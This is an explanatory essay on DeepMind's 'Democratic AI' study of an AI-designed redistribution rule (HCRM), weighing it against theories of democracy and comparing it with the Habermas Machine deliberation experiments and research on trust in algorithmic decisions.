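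Deliberative democrats, who draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, want the strength of the arguments to decide, and they expect people to change their preferences as they talk. Sætra and colleagues argue that algorithms that count up preferences can't allow for this. That is only partly true of the DeepMind study, where people voted after playing under both rules and could change their minds through experience. But nobody had to give a reason for a vote or listen to anyone else's, and a head player who thought a rule was unfair could protest only by keeping their coins.

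The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects that Habermas makes politics too rational. She argues that politics also involves power, emotion and identity, and that people can't and shouldn't try to resolve every conflict. Koster and colleagues describe voting as a tool for achieving consensus, which fits badly with both Mouffe's view and their own results. When HCRM beat the liberal egalitarian rule with about 54% of the votes, the other 46% of voters had not agreed to it. In a democracy they could campaign to reverse the result, but the players in DeepMind's experiment voted only once.

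No procedure could fully satisfy all these thinkers, because they disagree. Schumpeter would leave policy to leaders, while deliberative democrats want citizens to argue about it. Sætra and colleagues ask only that researchers who talk of democratising something base their use of the word on one of these models, and not just on a majority vote.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) uses a less demanding definition, in which a process is democratic if participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. The DeepMind ballot meets this definition, because each of the four votes had the same effect on which referee ran the bonus rounds. The definition is harder to apply to the design of HCRM, because the players in the final experiments took no part in designing it.

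### The team's replies

Koster and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They distinguish developing a policy from implementing it, which they would leave to elected representatives. This answers Schumpeter's concern about leadership well, since politicians could examine a rule like HCRM, change it and answer for the consequences at the next election. It answers the other concerns less well, because whoever writes a proposal influences the outcome even if somebody else makes the final decision.

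In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues concede most of the other objections. They write that training AI systems on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy" and overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules and selecting representatives by lot. They also hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by talking. The team and its critics therefore largely agree about what the method lacks, and mostly disagree about whether to call it democratic.

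Another possible defence comes from theorists who judge a democracy by how its parts work together. According to *Language, agency, and deliberation*, a forum that falls short on its own may still contribute to the wider system, for example by putting an issue on the agenda. A rule like HCRM could do this if it led to a public debate about, say, how harshly to treat people who contribute little. But somebody would have to start that debate, and the experiment was not connected to one.

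### Who sets the agenda

Each player had one vote between two rules, and the researchers decided almost everything else. They chose a game in which the only question was how to share the fund, so players couldn't vote to change the endowments, even though these caused the inequality.

The researchers also chose what a rule could take into account. The designer's only inputs were endowments and contributions, so it could not have learned to give more to a player in greater need, however many voters wanted that. The team picked the rival rules, recruited the voters, and decided when to stop repeating the cycle and which version to test. The ballot had no option to reject both rules.

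Somebody has to make these choices in an experiment, and they do little harm if the result is a journal article. They would matter much more if a government cited the vote as a reason to adopt the rule.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the public had more control. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this discriminated against old people and ignored medical urgency. Patients, experts and advocates argued about the rule in public consultations. The process took 20 years and led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Participants could argue about which factors the rule should include, whereas the DeepMind team had decided this before anyone voted on its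 redistribution rules.

*Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* similarly argues, again based on Habermas, that participants should be able to challenge how researchers have framed a problem and help set the agenda.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for measuring how much power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed over to a democratic process:

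| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which decides when to consult people and about what |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure |
| 3 | Produces a decision that the authority can't veto |
| 4 | Does the same, and starts automatically when agreed conditions arise |
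| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

They don't rate the DeepMind study, but its two kinds of vote would probably belong at different levels. The vote on the bonus rounds is close to level 3, since the team let the ballots determine each referee's chances of being chosen and kept no veto. But that vote covered only four rounds of a game. The design of the rule is at level 1 at most, because votes in the pilot games informed the formula for the virtual players, and the researchers decided how to use those votes.

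Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project gave participants more say over content. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic still decided what to do with their answers. It edited the principles, trained a research model on the result, and used one of the principles to train a model that it released.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because a binding process can commit everyone to a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. By that standard, it is good that the votes of a few thousand online workers did not bind anybody outside the game.

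Sætra and colleagues also fear that power will go to the corporations that have the data, computing power and expertise, and that the result would be closer to oligarchy than to democracy. The DeepMind study is weak evidence for this, because a university could repeat most of the work. The networks were tiny, and paying all 4,776 participants in Experiments 1 to 3 the maximum of £8 would have cost about £38,000. The team has also released the data from these experiments. A university may not be able to do the same with systems built on large language models.

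### Adding discussion

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to help people deliberate, on 5,734 people in the UK. Four of the paper's twelve authors had also worked on the redistribution study.

Participants worked in groups of about five, and each spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and decide which statements to show the group. Like the Democratic AI designer, it tested its proposals on simulated voters first.

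People then ranked the statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system drafted new statements in response, and the group voted again. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

In one experiment, each of 75 groups had an extra member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with human referees in Experiment 4. The machine also wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

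The results from the criticism stage are more relevant to whether the system adds deliberation. In three groups of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked whatever came last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given the criticisms. People ranked those statements lower than the ones that took the criticisms into account.

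People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that split four to one scored 60 points. The average rose by about eight points. In the first set of participants, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions converged in much the same way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than the AI.

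The system also gave minorities some protection. They made up 29% of a group on average, and in an analysis of the texts, the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But opinions still moved towards the majority more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than towards the minority (20% to 26%).

The Habermas Machine therefore supplies an exchange of reasons and a chance to change the proposal, both of which the redistribution study lacked. Sætra doesn't think this is enough. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, he argues that people who communicate only through a machine are not deliberating. They never have to face one another, and he thinks the friction of doing so helps people understand each other's values. He also points out that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came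 to respect or trust each other more.

The machine's developers, Tessler and colleagues, partly accept this in their 2026 paper. They say that the format loses opportunities to build trust and empathy, although people may speak more honestly in private. They also acknowledge that participants could misstate their opinions to influence the result, and they leave open who should train and run such a system.

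Other critics question the goal of agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the training goal, the data and the voting rule all reflect somebody's idea of what deliberation is for. The researchers also controlled the agenda, since they used a language model to generate the questions and then vetted them. The machine doesn't check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a group's false beliefs.

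It is also unclear whether the method would work for large groups. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement designed to please thousands of people might contain very little substance. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. Participants would still have to read, write and come back for each stage. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes handing this work to AI representatives, which would save people time but give them even less contact with each other.

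Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were reacting to the idea of such a system and had not tried one. No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments with people.

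### How far the votes carry beyond the game

Even if a majority vote is the right test, it matters whether HCRM would keep its majority outside the game. Its margins in the game show how much preferences would have to change for it to lose. Against the strict egalitarian rule, HCRM would have lost its majority if 126 of the 776 voters (about one in six) had switched sides. Against the libertarian rule, 81 of 740 (about one in nine) would have been enough. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, it would have lost its majority if only 80 of 1,744 voters (about one in 22) had switched, by the journal article's count, or 68 of 1,768 (one in 26), by the supplement's.

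Real policies involve much more money than the few pounds at stake in the game. The data can't show whether this matters, because the team set the value of a coin so that every group played for about the same amount on average. Larger sums might make people more selfish or make them think harder about which rule is fair. Tessler and colleagues similarly ask whether people would still use their system in good faith if the political stakes were real.

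The players were also online workers, who may differ from the general public. The nearest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, whose developers held three weekly sessions with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as online workers had, and their agreement rose in the same way. This is mildly reassuring, but approving a statement about Brexit is very different from voting on how to divide money. The DeepMind team recorded no personal information about its players, so nobody can check whether older or richer people voted differently, or adjust the results to match the population.

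### Earned money

A computer assigned the endowments at random, whereas people often feel they have earned their income. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, asked 506 people in the UK and Germany how to divide tokens fairly between two hypothetical players. When one player had earned 100 tokens in a task that rewarded effort and the other had earned none, 76.48% left the tokens where they were and 21.94% split them equally.

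HCRM broadly follows the liberal egalitarian idea that people aren't responsible for their endowments, which could be a problem if players had earned them. The liberal egalitarian rule can pay the player with the largest endowment less than he put in, even when everyone contributes everything. Voters may accept that when he got his coins by luck, but object if he worked for them.

The people in the survey, however, had nothing to gain from their answers. The DeepMind players voted mainly to increase their own payouts, and a tail player gets the same number of coins whether or not the head player earned his endowment. Earned endowments would therefore probably change votes less than they change opinions about fairness. But the result against the libertarian rule would reverse if only one voter in nine switched sides.

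### Knowing that the referee is a machine

The players in DeepMind's experiment didn't know that an AI system had designed one of their rules. Koster and colleagues suggest that people might have preferred human referees if they had known which ones were human, but add that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for a person.

Chugunova and Luhan tested this kind of preference in an experiment with 212 people, nearly all students. Most earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test. They then saw what another player had earned and chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them. Each player made this choice six times, with different partners.

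The 192 players each chose six times, and they picked the algorithm in 733 of the 1,152 choices (63.6%). That majority is too large to attribute to chance, even if every player made the same choice all six times.

The researchers expected people to prefer the algorithm when they feared a human would be biased. To create a possible source of bias, they told some groups which of two paintings each member and the human decision-maker preferred. This made almost no difference. Players chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time with this information and 63.3% without it.

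The players may have chosen the algorithm because it reflected many people's views, rather than because it was a machine. They knew that it followed the judgements of several hundred people about what was fair, while the human decision-maker was a single anonymous participant. HCRM might benefit from the same preference, because its training drew on games played by thousands of people.

But once players saw the results, they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, even after the researchers controlled for what the decisions were. Labelling the referees in Experiment 4 could therefore have helped HCRM or hurt it. In Experiments 2 and 3, a computer applied both rules, so the label would probably have mattered less.

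### Explaining the rule

Players had to work out how HCRM operated from ten rounds of play. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes behave differently when they read a description instead, particularly when making risky choices, and that the wording would probably matter. If players had known from the start that HCRM paid almost nothing for low contributions, they might have contributed more in the early rounds, and they might also have liked the rule less.

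Chugunova and Luhan's results give some reason to expect this. Their participants tolerated decisions based on an idea of fairness they didn't share, but reacted very badly to decisions that followed no recognisable principle. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and the human decision-makers 3%, because the algorithm decided separately about the tokens from each task. In the University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* announcement, Luhan suggested that more consistent algorithms could win more public support, even for morally significant decisions.

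HCRM is consistent, but Koster and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fit any one philosophy of fairness. Most people would recognise the principle "We pay you according to the share of your money that you put in", but it is harder to explain why someone who put in 40% should get almost nothing.
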